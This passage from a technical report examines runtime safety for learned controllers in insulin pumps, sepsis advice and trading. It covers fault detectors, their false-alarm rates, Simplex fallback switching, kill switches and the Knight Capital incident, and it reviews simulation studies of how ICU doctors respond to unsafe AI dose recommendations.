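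The same researchers, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, used a lower threshold in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026). They let each detector flag about 5% of normal steps, and PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps. The study used other faults and environments, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. A short delay is also less impressive when false alarms are frequent. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would raise its first alarm about 20 steps after a fault, on average.

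Some detectors' scores also rise during a run even when nothing is wrong. In the July study, Lyapunov divergence had an AUROC of 0.901 when the researchers compared each run's later steps with its earlier ones, but only 0.539 when they compared faulty and normal runs at the same steps. An insulin detector could likewise seem to work if its score always rises after breakfast and the test fault always starts at 9 a.m. Engineers should therefore compare faulty mornings with normal ones.

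### A negative result on irreversibility

The November study tested whether a detector improves if it also evaluates transitions in reverse. One network estimates how likely the next state is given the present state and action, and another estimates how likely the present state is given the next one. The researchers hoped that comparing the two would cancel out transitions that are hard to predict in either direction, leaving the abnormal ones.

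Mittag and colleagues tested 15 detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The new detector, ACTI, had the highest average AUROC, 0.958 against 0.917 for PEDM. A simpler version without the reverse network differed from ACTI by only 0.002 in AUROC, which was not statistically significant, and raised alarms about two steps sooner. They recommend the simpler version.

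The improvement over PEDM seems to come from more ordinary choices. In one set of tests, averaging the score over 20 steps raised AUROC by 0.040 but added four steps of delay. Comparing each score with normal scores from the same point in a run raised AUROC by 0.009 and shortened the delay by 16 steps. The researchers needed the forward-only version as a control to avoid crediting the improvement to the wrong idea.

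The main results cover only four faults: sensor noise, missing values, a sudden shift in observations, and a stuck control. They do not cover slow drift or delayed observations. On LunarLander with gradual drift, ACTI's AUROC was 0.724, about the same as PEDM's 0.729.

### A detector with two statistics

Aljaafari and colleagues tested how simple a detector can be. An earlier method, DEXTER, calculates 794 statistics for each measurement over a short window. Their detector, DEEDEE, uses only the average over the last ten steps and the similarity between the latest value and the others in the window. It trained in about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and four minutes for PEDM.

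DEEDEE was good at detecting added noise in which each error depends on earlier ones. The paper states that it beat PEDM in all 12 tests with noisy observations, although the published table shows 11. DEEDEE was much worse at detecting large changes to the forces or actions of a simulated robot arm. In four of those five tests, PEDM's AUROC was 0.95 to 0.99, while DEEDEE's was 0.65 to 0.72. A detector of this kind needs little computation and could monitor for sensor faults, but an engineer would still need a prediction-based detector for changes in how the system responds.

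### What a conformal threshold guarantees

*Conformal prediction* sets a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. Suppose an engineer records 999 scores during normal operation and sets the threshold at the 990th smallest. If the next normal score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten and causing a false alarm. This holds for any distribution of scores.

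The guarantee requires the scores to be *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering is equally likely. Glucose readings taken five minutes apart are not exchangeable because each resembles the last. The 999 readings would also cover only three and a half days. The engineer could instead record the highest score on each of 99 normal days and use the largest as the threshold. If days are exchangeable, at most 1% of normal days would then produce an alarm. Market days fit this assumption less well because calm and turbulent days come in clusters.

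The 1% false-alarm rate is also an average, so the rate could be close to zero at night and 5% after meals. The method does not guarantee that the detector will flag a fault, since a detector that produced random numbers would have the same guaranteed false-alarm rate.

Prashant and colleagues also claim to guarantee the detection rate. Their detector uses five networks that reconstruct the next state, and it raises an alarm only if all five errors reach a threshold based on errors for normal transitions, meaning those from the training environment. For a 95% detection rate, the published method sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of these normal errors. A single network would then catch at least 95% of unfamiliar transitions if its errors on them tend to be at least as large as on normal ones, but it would also flag 95% of normal transitions. Requiring all five networks to agree reduces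 false alarms, but it can reduce detections below 95%. The calibration data contain no unfamiliar transitions, so they can't confirm the claimed rate.

The detector still did better overall than four others in four simulated tasks, with AUROCs between 0.759 and 0.875. PEDM scored 0.648 on LunarLander in these tests, against 0.874 in OOD-RL-Bench. One likely reason is that Prashant and colleagues chose altered settings at random from ranges that included the original value, so some changes were tiny. A detector's AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the faults.

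### How many false alarms a day

A false-alarm rate of 1% per decision sounds low, but the number of alarms depends on how often the controller acts:

| Controller | Decisions | False alarms at 1% | Rate needed for a tolerable number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 288 a day | About 3 a day | 1 in 2,016 for one a week |
| Sepsis adviser | 18 in three days | At least one for 17% of patients, if independent | 1 in 1,800 for one in every 100 patients |
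| Trading agent | 23,400 in a 6.5-hour session | About 234 a session | 1 in 23,400 for one a session |

Real faults are rare, so most alarms will be false. If a tube that delivers insulin fails once a month, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate gives about 86 false alarms for each real failure, and the user may start to ignore them. At the 5% rate in the November study, a detector would raise 14 false alarms a day for the insulin controller and 1,170 a session for the trading agent.

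Using several detectors to cover different faults increases the number of false alarms. Eight detectors, each with a 1% false alarm rate, could produce up to 23 false alarms a day for the insulin controller. An engineer can require three high scores in a row before raising an alarm, which would reduce each detector's false alarm rate to one in a million if successive scores were independent. Real scores rise and fall together, so the improvement would be smaller, and the rule would delay the insulin controller's alarms by ten minutes.

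*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) recommends a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The requirement should also limit the detection delay. For example, a detector for an insulin pump might have to catch 95% of blocked tubes within two hours and give at most one false alarm a week.

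### Evidence from patients and markets

Researchers have tested fault detectors on real patients' data, although not with deep reinforcement learning controllers. Much of this work concerns infusion sets, the tubes and needles that carry insulin from a pump into the body. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* explains that pumps can monitor pressure in the tube, but many failures don't trigger the alarm. A detector can instead check whether glucose stays high despite repeated doses.

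*Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* describes such a detector, built with data from patients who controlled their own insulin and tested on ten infusion sets from an automated-insulin study at a diabetes camp. It caught both failures and gave 0.32 false alarms a day, or about one every three days, which is far more practical than false alarms on 1% of readings. However, a detector that catches only half of all failures would have a 25% chance of catching both.

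The review *Artificial Intelligence for Diabetes Management and Decision Support* covers two detectors of faulty glucose readings. One gave promising results in a test on 23 critically ill patients, some with sepsis. The other used data from 51 patients. Both look for specific known faults, which is easier than recognising any unfamiliar condition.

Evidence from markets is less direct. *FineFT* (2025) trains several agents for different market conditions and tests them in a simulator built on futures data from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026) cites reports that systems that switch between agents earn better risk-adjusted returns, but returns don't show how often the detector was right or how late it was. The paper also warns that a slow detector leaves the wrong policy in place and a fast one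 causes unnecessary switching.

Measuring delay is harder in a market because nobody can tell exactly when conditions changed. Trading results also reveal a change slowly. In the earlier example, chance price movements change the cost of a 100,000-share order by about $24,000. If a new regime adds $3,000 to the average cost, the firm needs about 256 orders before the increase is twice its standard error. By then, the increase has cost the firm about $768,000. A detector that monitors prices and the order book could react much sooner, but only if the change shows up in that data.

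### Unfamiliar but safe, familiar but dangerous

An alarm means that conditions are unusual, but the policy may still perform well. Aljaafari and colleagues tested DEEDEE on noise that reduced the policy's reward by only 1% and on noise that halved it. DEEDEE detected the first almost as well as the second, with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.93. A controller that stopped for every such alarm would often stop unnecessarily.

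Failing to flag a state where the policy is wrong is more dangerous than a false alarm. Hodge and colleagues point out that a model can make mistakes in regions its training data cover well, because it learned them badly. The sepsis network that gave less treatment as lactate rose may be an example. Its training data included very ill patients, so a detector might not flag them. Repeated doses of insulin can also add up to too much while each glucose reading still looks normal.

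Hodge and colleagues also distinguish conditions unfamiliar to the model from conditions outside the system's intended use. A pump may be intended for children even though its training data include few of them. An alarm for a child then reveals a gap in the training data, and the developers can't dismiss it as misuse.

### Predicting violations instead of novelty

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor meant to predict harm directly. The monitor uses the policy's own estimates of the value of each action and groups states with similar estimates. If the groups are five points wide, it treats a state with estimates of 41, 38 and 12 for three actions as the same as one with estimates of 44, 36 and 14. A separate model learns which combinations of these grouped states tend to occur in runs that end in a safety violation. The monitor raises an alarm when the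 upper end of its confidence interval for the probability of a violation reaches 50%.

The team tested it on 1,000 runs of each of three simulated tasks:

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps left after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | 11 (1% of safe runs) | 104 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 132 of 132 | 2 (0.2%) | 74 |
| Driving on a motorway | 40 of 59 | 46 (4.8%) | 3 |

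The first two results are excellent, but on the motorway the monitor missed a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false.

SMARLA can't replace an OOD detector. Its test runs came from the same policies and simulators as its training runs, so they don't show what happens when conditions change. The monitor ignores any group of states that was absent from its training data. It also relies on the policy's value estimates, which can be confidently wrong for unfamiliar actions. Each monitor's training data included more than 200 runs that ended in a violation. Developers of an insulin controller could produce that many only in a simulator, so the monitor would learn its warning signs from simulated patients.

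## Handing control to a simpler controller

An alarm helps only if something safer can take over. A *fallback controller* is a simpler, better understood controller that takes over when the learned one is not trusted. For an insulin pump, it may just stop the insulin. For a trading agent, it may buy the same number of shares every minute. Engineers also have to decide when to switch to the fallback, because even a perfect one can't prevent harm if it starts too late.

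### The Simplex architecture

The standard design, *Simplex*, combines an advanced controller (here the learned policy), a trusted baseline controller to fall back on, and a decision module that chooses which of them acts. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers originally used Simplex to test new controllers and update software on running systems, and that they must design the switching rule for each use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on Simplex because the design limits what a learned controller may do without requiring anyone to verify the network.

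*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind on F-16 fighter jets, where the advanced controller is a human pilot. When the jet is about to hit the ground, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Engineers could check the manoeuvre thoroughly because it is always the same.

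### Switching while the baseline can still cope

A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can't save it. The decision module therefore has to ask whether the baseline could still keep the system safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, call the states where it could the *recoverable region*, R. If f(s, a) is the state that follows action a in state s, and β(s) is the baseline's action, R is the largest set in which every state s meets two conditions:

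s is not unsafe, and f(s, β(s)) ∈ R

The decision module must switch to the baseline whenever the policy proposes an action a for which f(s, a) ∉ R. If the system starts in R, it stays there and never reaches an unsafe state, because every action the module accepts and every action the baseline takes keeps it in R. This holds for any network, provided that f is accurate. When f is uncertain, the module can calculate every state that might come next and switch if any of them lies outside R.

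Some designers instead simulate the learned controller and switch only when the simulation enters an unsafe state. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) show in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that this popular rule doesn't guarantee safety, because by then the baseline may have too little time to avoid the danger. Switching at the edge of R is safe, but it sometimes interrupts a learned controller that would have avoided the danger.

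Simple arithmetic gives a rough version of R for an insulin pump whose baseline stops all delivery. Suppose each unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, and 1.5 units beyond the background dose are still active. Those units will lower glucose by another 60 mg/dL, so a patient at a healthy 110 mg/dL is heading for about 50 even if delivery stops now. Stopping delivery alone keeps glucose at or above 70 mg/dL only if the pump switches to the baseline at 130 mg/dL or higher.

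As with the earlier limit on active insulin, the module should accept a dose u only if

G − 40 × (I + u) ≥ 70

where G is glucose and I is active insulin. At 134 mg/dL with 1.5 units active, it would accept 0.1 units, which leads to exactly 70, but would switch if the policy proposed 0.2. The arithmetic leaves out the slow rise in glucose when the pump also withholds background insulin, and the fall that exercise can cause. It needs margins too. If the sensor could read 10 mg/dL too high and a unit could lower glucose by 50, the switch would have to come at 70 + 10 + 75 = 155 mg/dL.

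### Returning control without rapid switching

Early versions of Simplex kept the baseline in control until a person re-enabled the advanced controller. This is cautious, but a brief sensor fault could leave a patient on the crude baseline all night. Returning control as soon as the danger has passed can instead cause *chatter*, in which control alternates rapidly between the two. If the switching point is 130 mg/dL and readings taken every five minutes run 129, 131, 128, 132, control switches at each new reading.

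A common remedy for rapid switching between controllers is *hysteresis*, which uses separate thresholds for leaving and returning. The pump might switch to the baseline at 130 and return control only at 145. Hobbs and colleagues also describe *latched* systems, which keep the fallback in control for a fixed time or until a person approves the return. Phan and colleagues simulate the learned controller for several steps and return control only if it wouldn't trigger another switch. Their simpler alternative requires the current state to be far enough from any state that would trigger a switch. As printed, the formula uses the largest distance to those states instead of the smallest, so it could approve a return right beside the boundary. The module would still check the next action, so the likely result is rapid switching rather than harm.

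The two controllers' outputs may also differ sharply at handover. Suppose a PID baseline, which responds partly to accumulated past errors, sits idle for an hour while glucose is 150 and its target is 110. It adds up 12 errors of 40, one every five minutes, for a total of 480. If it gives 0.001 units for each point of that total, its first dose includes 0.48 units for errors that the learned policy may already have treated. *Bumpless transfer* prevents this by adjusting the idle controller's total so that its first output matches the last dose delivered. Hobbs and colleagues also mention mixing the two outputs gradually as the system nears the boundary.

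A smooth handover can be the wrong choice in an emergency. If a patient's blood glucose is heading for 50 mg/dL, the insulin pump should stop at once. But suddenly stopping a vasopressor is dangerous, so if a system that advises on sepsis treatment fails, the clinician should continue from the present dose and adjust it. The screen has to show that dose even when it shows no recommendation.

### The Neural Simplex experiment

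Phan and colleagues tested their version of Simplex on a simulated artificial pancreas. The baseline controller turns the insulin pump off, and a state counts as recoverable if glucose would then stay above about 72 mg/dL. While the baseline is in control, the system also retrains the network, penalising any proposed action that would have triggered a switch.

The team deliberately stopped the network's first training early, after 107,000 steps, so that it would make mistakes. They then ran the whole system from 10,000 random starting states. The baseline had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. To see what retraining had changed, they ran the old and new networks without the baseline from the same 1,000 starting states:

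| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached an unrecoverable state | 1,000 | 0 |
| Average length, out of 500 steps | 217 | 500 |
| Average return | 824 | 2,402 |

The improvement is large, but the task was easy. The simulation covered only background insulin between meals, and the decision module used the same equations as the simulated patient, so its predictions were exact. The controller also observed the insulin in the patient's blood, which a real pump can only estimate. The paper reports 61 updates to the network, but the method makes one at every step when the baseline is in control, and there were at least 250 such steps, so it is unclear how much retraining produced the result.

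Retraining also invalidates any proof about the old weights, but the switching rule still applies because it never depended on them.

In a separate test on balancing a pendulum, the team compared two ways of training a network with a baseline controller as its fallback. In the first, the software replaced each unrecoverable action with the baseline's action and trained the network on the replacement. The resulting policies still proposed unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs. The second method penalized the network for its own unrecoverable proposals, and the resulting policies made no such proposals in any test run. A network can evidently come to depend on its fallback if training leaves out its mistakes.

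### Replacing the network without repeating the safety argument

If a safety argument depends only on the decision module and the baseline, a developer should be able to install a new network without redoing the argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when this is true. Suppose the module wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5% of the time, and the network may propose another action after each rejection. If the errors are independent and all ten proposals are unsafe, the chance that the module accepts one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 50 unsafe proposals, it is 92%. A new network that retries more often could therefore be more dangerous with the same module.

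The remedy is to calculate the whole set of permitted actions at each decision before seeing the network's proposed action, and to limit the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. The network must also be unable to send the pump or exchange any action outside this set. The total risk is then at most the sum of these chances over all decisions, plus the risk that the baseline controller fails.

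Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that no switching rule can escape. Suppose a patient at 110 mg/dL either has no extra active insulin or has 1.5 units from an injection that the pump doesn't know about. A small dose may be fine in one case and dangerous in the other, but the pump sees the same data. The theorem states that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the chance of permitting an unsafe action, β is the chance of failing to permit a useful one, and δ measures how well the data distinguish the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ is 0 and the module permits the useful dose 90% of the time, it must accept at least a 90% risk of permitting a dangerous one. Better software can't help here, but asking the user about recent injections might.

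### Fallbacks for an insulin pump

The best fallback depends on what went wrong. The table applies four fallbacks to the patient at 110 mg/dL with 1.5 units of insulin active, assuming each gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by 4 mg/dL.

| Fallback | Result for this patient | Best use | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend insulin | About 50 mg/dL | Glucose is falling but still recoverable | High glucose and acid build-up in the blood if it lasts for hours |
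| Fixed basal rate | About 50, with less recovery afterwards | Sensor data are missing | Keeps delivering while glucose falls unseen |
| Rescue carbohydrate | About 70 with 5 g, or 90 with 10 g | Suspension would come too late | The person may be asleep or unable to swallow |
| Manual care | Depends on how quickly someone treats the low | The sensor or pump has failed | The person may not know how much insulin is active |

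Some evidence from patients suggests that suspending insulin helps. The insurer BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina's *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* reviews two randomised trials, including ASPIRE, which tested a pump that suspends insulin at a low-glucose threshold. Both found significantly less low glucose, but one reported low-glucose episodes in a nonstandard way, and the other's result lost statistical significance in a further analysis. *KnowSafe* (2023) points out that shutting down the pump does not maintain normal treatment, and that corrective action must meet strict time limits.

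Commercial systems already switch to fallbacks when the glucose sensor stops sending data. A July 2026 comparison by ADCES (2026), the US association of diabetes educators, shows how much the designs differ:

| System | What it does without sensor data | How full automation returns |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Gives a basal rate set by the algorithm, then goes to manual mode if the user enters no blood reading in time | After an exit to manual mode, the user enters a blood reading |
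| t:slim X2 and Mobi | Go to the programmed basal rate after 20 minutes | Automatically |
| Omnipod 5 | Gives a basal rate set by the algorithm after 20 minutes | Automatically |
| twiist | Returns to the programmed basal rate within 30 minutes, once data have been missing for 15 | Automatically |
| iLet | Doses from blood readings that the user enters, for up to 72 hours, then delivers no insulin | When the sensor reconnects |

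The iLet keeps more of its automation than the others but has no manual mode, so a user whose sensor supply runs out needs another way to take insulin. If Omnipod 5 suspends insulin for too long, it sounds an alarm and delivers insulin at the algorithm's basal rate until the user responds.

ADCES advises users of these systems to treat mild lows with 5 to 10 grams of carbohydrate instead of the traditional 15, because the algorithm will already have cut insulin. That advice fits the patient above, who needs 5 grams to stay at 70. A person with three extra units of active insulin would need 20 grams, so a pump that prompts for carbohydrate should calculate the amount from how much insulin is active.

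### Fallbacks for a hedging order

Stopping the agent is also an incomplete fallback in trading. Cancelling its orders prevents new trades but leaves the firm's existing positions in place. Suppose a firm has sold options and its agent must buy 100,000 shares at about $50 within 30 minutes to hedge them. After 15 minutes, the agent has bought 60,000 shares and a detector raises an alarm. If the agent stops then, the firm still has 40,000 shares of the hedge left to buy, four times the 10,000-share limit set earlier.

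The next table again assumes that the price typically moves by one cent in a second and that trading costs follow the square-root rule for a share with a daily volume of 100 million. The last column shows the typical gain or loss from price movements over the next 15 minutes.

| Fallback | Trading cost | Typical gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Halt and cancel all orders | $0 | $12,000 |
| Buy the other 40,000 on a fixed schedule, about 2,700 a minute | $800 | $7,000 |
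| Gradually sell the 60,000 already bought | $1,500 | $22,000 |
| Hand over to a trader, who needs five minutes to check the position and then buys steadily | $800 | $9,000 |

Halting would cost the firm $40,000 if the price suddenly rose 2%, even though it appears to cost nothing. Gradual unwinding is the worst choice here because it removes a hedge the firm needs. It suits shares the firm never meant to own, or cases where it also closes the option position.

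The firm could instead buy all 40,000 shares at once. If sellers offer 2,000 shares at each one-cent step, the purchase would use up 20 steps and cost about $3,800 more than buying them all at the best price. In a thinly traded share, buying this quickly could cost more than the firm might lose by staying exposed. Selling a large holding quickly has the same problem, since each sale lowers the price of the next.

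A fixed schedule is therefore a reasonable default for this order. It needs only a clock, a correct position and a price limit, not a forecast. But other traders may notice equal purchases at equal intervals. And if the alarm came from a frozen price feed, the firm would be buying without knowing the current price. In that case it needs a second price source or a human trader.

### Kill switches

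A *kill switch* immediately disables trading by an agent, a desk or a whole firm. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry body FIA, describes switches that block new orders and cancel outstanding ones, and some that still allow orders that reduce risk. Without that exception, a kill switch on the hedging agent would also block the fixed schedule.

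FIA treats the kill switch as a last resort, after limits on individual orders and positions. It recommends that firms make the switch specific enough to stop just one trading system, and let both the trader and the person responsible for risk use it. If a broker stops a customer's trading, the customer shouldn't be able to override that. The switch may run separately from the trading software, which helps if that software freezes.

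The exchange can also provide *cancel-on-disconnect*, which tries to cancel a session's waiting orders when its connection fails. Orders from the firm's other sessions stay in the market. FIA wants this service to be optional because cancelling can add risk, for example when one side of a hedge has already traded and the other is still waiting. Exchanges should also offer an independent way to view and cancel orders. A major network failure at the firm can disable this too, leaving cancel-on-disconnect as the only automatic way to remove orders.

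### How Knight Capital kept trading for 45 minutes

The failure of the US broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 shows what can happen when a firm has no procedure for stopping. It involved ordinary software, not reinforcement learning. The US securities regulator, the SEC, set out the facts in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

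A technician had copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to exchanges. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an old setting that activated this function. Because a change in 2005 had disconnected the part that counted completed trades, the server kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests.

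Knight turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted short sales, and lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

An internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff also saw a large position building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but no software stopped orders once the account exceeded it. If the $6.65 billion of positions built up evenly over 45 minutes, they passed $2 million within the first second. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, gave no automatic alarm, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

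Knight had no procedure for halting the order router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept sending orders. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Returning to the previous version is a common fallback in software, but here that version contained the fault, so the change activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

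An automatic stop would have limited Knight's position, but the firm would still have needed a way to unwind what it had bought and sold. A stop procedure therefore has to cover the position as well as the orders.

### Testing a fallback before it is needed

A fallback may run only a few times a year, so faults in it can stay hidden. Engineers can find them by deliberately causing failures in a simulator. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) describes 882 injected faults for each patient scenario, with varied errors, start times and durations. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2022) bases its simulated faults on real device recalls. In one recall, a software fault could occur as a large insulin dose finished, and a user who didn't know how much insulin was active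 might then take more.

Engineers should also test the fallback with a delayed alarm. Suppose a patient is on the boundary, at 130 mg/dL with 1.5 units active, and a faulty policy gives an extra 0.1 units every five minutes. If the alarm comes 30 minutes late, the patient has received another 0.6 units, and glucose will fall to about 46 mg/dL instead of 70 even after insulin is suspended. If a trading agent wrongly buys 1,000 shares a second, a ten-second delay adds 10,000 shares. Engineers can then require the detector to raise the alarm within the longest delay that the fallback can tolerate.

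| Test | Insulin pump | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Injected fault | Sensor stuck at 180 mg/dL | Price feed frozen or messages repeated |
| Delayed alarm | 10, 30 and 60 minutes | 1, 10 and 60 seconds |
| Bad starting state | 110 mg/dL with 1.5 units active, user asleep | 40,000 shares unhedged, cancellations unconfirmed |
| Shared failure | Policy and fallback read the same false glucose value | Policy and fallback run on the same failed server |
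| Unstable recovery | Sensor data return and disappear every few minutes | Connection drops again after each return |

A fallback can fail for the same reason as the main controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating a computer doesn't protect against faults that affect both copies, and recommends using different methods or sensors instead. If a glucose sensor is stuck at 180, a fallback that relies on the same sensor has no basis for suspending insulin, even when glucose is low.

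Some starting states are unsafe under any automatic fallback. Suspending insulin is not enough to protect the sleeping patient with a glucose of 110 mg/dL, who stays safe only if the pump's alarm wakes someone in time to give carbohydrate. Engineers should record such cases as limits of the design and switch to the fallback earlier where they can.

They must also keep the tests away from real patients and markets. In October 2011, ten months before its larger failure, Knight ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend. One desk's system was still using the test data to generate prices when trading opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

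## What human oversight can and cannot catch

Several of the fallbacks in the previous section depend on a person noticing a problem, understanding it and acting in time. People can oversee a controller by approving each action before it takes effect, by supervising it with the power to intervene, or by reviewing its decisions afterwards. Regulators usually call the first arrangement a *human in the loop*. It is easy to defend in public because a person has nominally checked every decision, but some controllers leave very little time for a real check.

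### Four hours, five minutes and one second

| Controller | Approving each action | Supervising | Reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis adviser, every 4 hours | Practical | A senior doctor follows recommendations across the ward | Daily, and after any sudden dose change |
| Insulin controller, every 5 minutes | Practical only for a few actions, such as meal doses | The user answers alarms | The clinic examines weeks of data |
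| Trading agent, every second | Impossible, but a trader can approve the whole order | A trader watches totals and can stop the agent | Daily, and after every alarm |

Suppose a controller recommends a dose every four hours, and a doctor needs five minutes to assess the patient and settle on a dose. With ten patients, this takes 50 minutes out of every four hours, which is demanding but possible. If an insulin controller adjusts the dose every five minutes and the user takes ten seconds to approve each one, approvals would take 48 minutes a day, and the user would have to respond 96 times during an eight-hour night. If a trading agent makes a decision every second, a trader who needs five minutes to understand a position would be 300 decisions behind before forming an opinion.

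People can review a controller's decisions afterwards, however fast it acts. This review comes too late for the patient or order concerned, but it can reveal patterns that are not visible in any single decision, such as small extra insulin doses that repeatedly add up to low glucose.

### Doctors given safe and unsafe advice

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether doctors would stop dangerous AI recommendations. They put 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart, a screen of AI advice and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour, saw the AI's doses, then prescribed again. The doctors also said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation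 if a machine were about to carry it out.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI. For two of each doctor's six patients, they chose doses that were far too high or too low. One recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The recommendation for the first patient was always safe, so that doctors would begin with some trust in the tool.

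Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe dose recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Doctors had already asked for one in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so some of these requests were unrelated to spotting an error. The share rose to 57% after unsafe advice. Doctors failed to stop between 6 and 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, depending on how one counts the requests.

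A doctor can reject a dose and still move towards it. Unsafe advice changed the doctors' own vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 for safe advice. For fluid the order was reversed, with changes of 40 mL an hour after unsafe advice and 80 after safe advice. The researchers measured the pull of the advice as

(final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

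The score measures how far a doctor moves from their initial dose towards the recommended one, from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it. For example, a doctor who starts at 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18 scores 0.2. The scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, so doctors may have changed the vasopressor dose more after unsafe advice simply because the recommended dose was further from their own.

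In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors (5%), both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it. With so few cases, the true share could be from under 1% to about 18%.

### What explanations changed

Developers often add explanations so that a doctor can spot faulty reasoning. The screen in this experiment showed four explanations: how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important measurements, and the three most influential training examples.

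*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reported where 19 of the doctors looked. The eye-tracking glasses did not work well enough on the others. The doctors' gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times with unsafe advice and 704 times with safe advice, and almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. Their gaze settled on the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but 19 doctors were too few to tell whether that gap was more than chance. Doctors did not look at the chart or the monitor more often when the advice was unsafe.

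Doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of the four types did not match how much they looked at each one. Every doctor saw all four explanations each time, so the experiment cannot show what they would have done without an explanation.

An earlier experiment did make that comparison. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors each to choose doses for 16 patients described on a computer. Each doctor saw some patients with no advice, some with other doctors' doses, some with an AI suggestion, and some with an AI suggestion plus a list of the measurements that had influenced it most. The table gives the average difference between the doses chosen with each kind of advice and those chosen for the same patients without advice.

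| Information shown | Fluid (mL an hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI suggestions shifted prescriptions significantly, and adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. Seeing other doctors' doses had no statistically significant effect. Nobody knows the best dose for these patients, so the study can't show whether the shifts would have helped or harmed them. It also tested only a simple explanation, and some doctors commented that the measurements listed in it made little physiological sense.

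*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. The 2023 paper cites a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. It cites another in which explanations did not protect doctors from bad advice on psychiatric drugs. The doctors in the simulated ward did far better, probably in part because the unsafe doses were so extreme.

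### What a mannequin study cannot show

In the simulation, a third of recommendations were unsafe. If a real adviser made one unsafe recommendation in 1,000, a doctor would see one about every 56 patients, after hundreds of decisions in which agreeing was harmless. Doctors might be much less alert by then, and an hour-long experiment can't measure that. The doctors also had a reason to be suspicious, because the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the tool on current patients.

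The doctors in the simulation had no time pressure and no other patients waiting. They made one decision per patient, so they couldn't see the effect of a dose and adjust the next one. In practice, doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the drug. Some of these differences could make the simulation harder than real care, where a doctor can examine a living patient and try a small change first. Evaluations of the AI Clinician on real wards can cover some of what the simulation left out.

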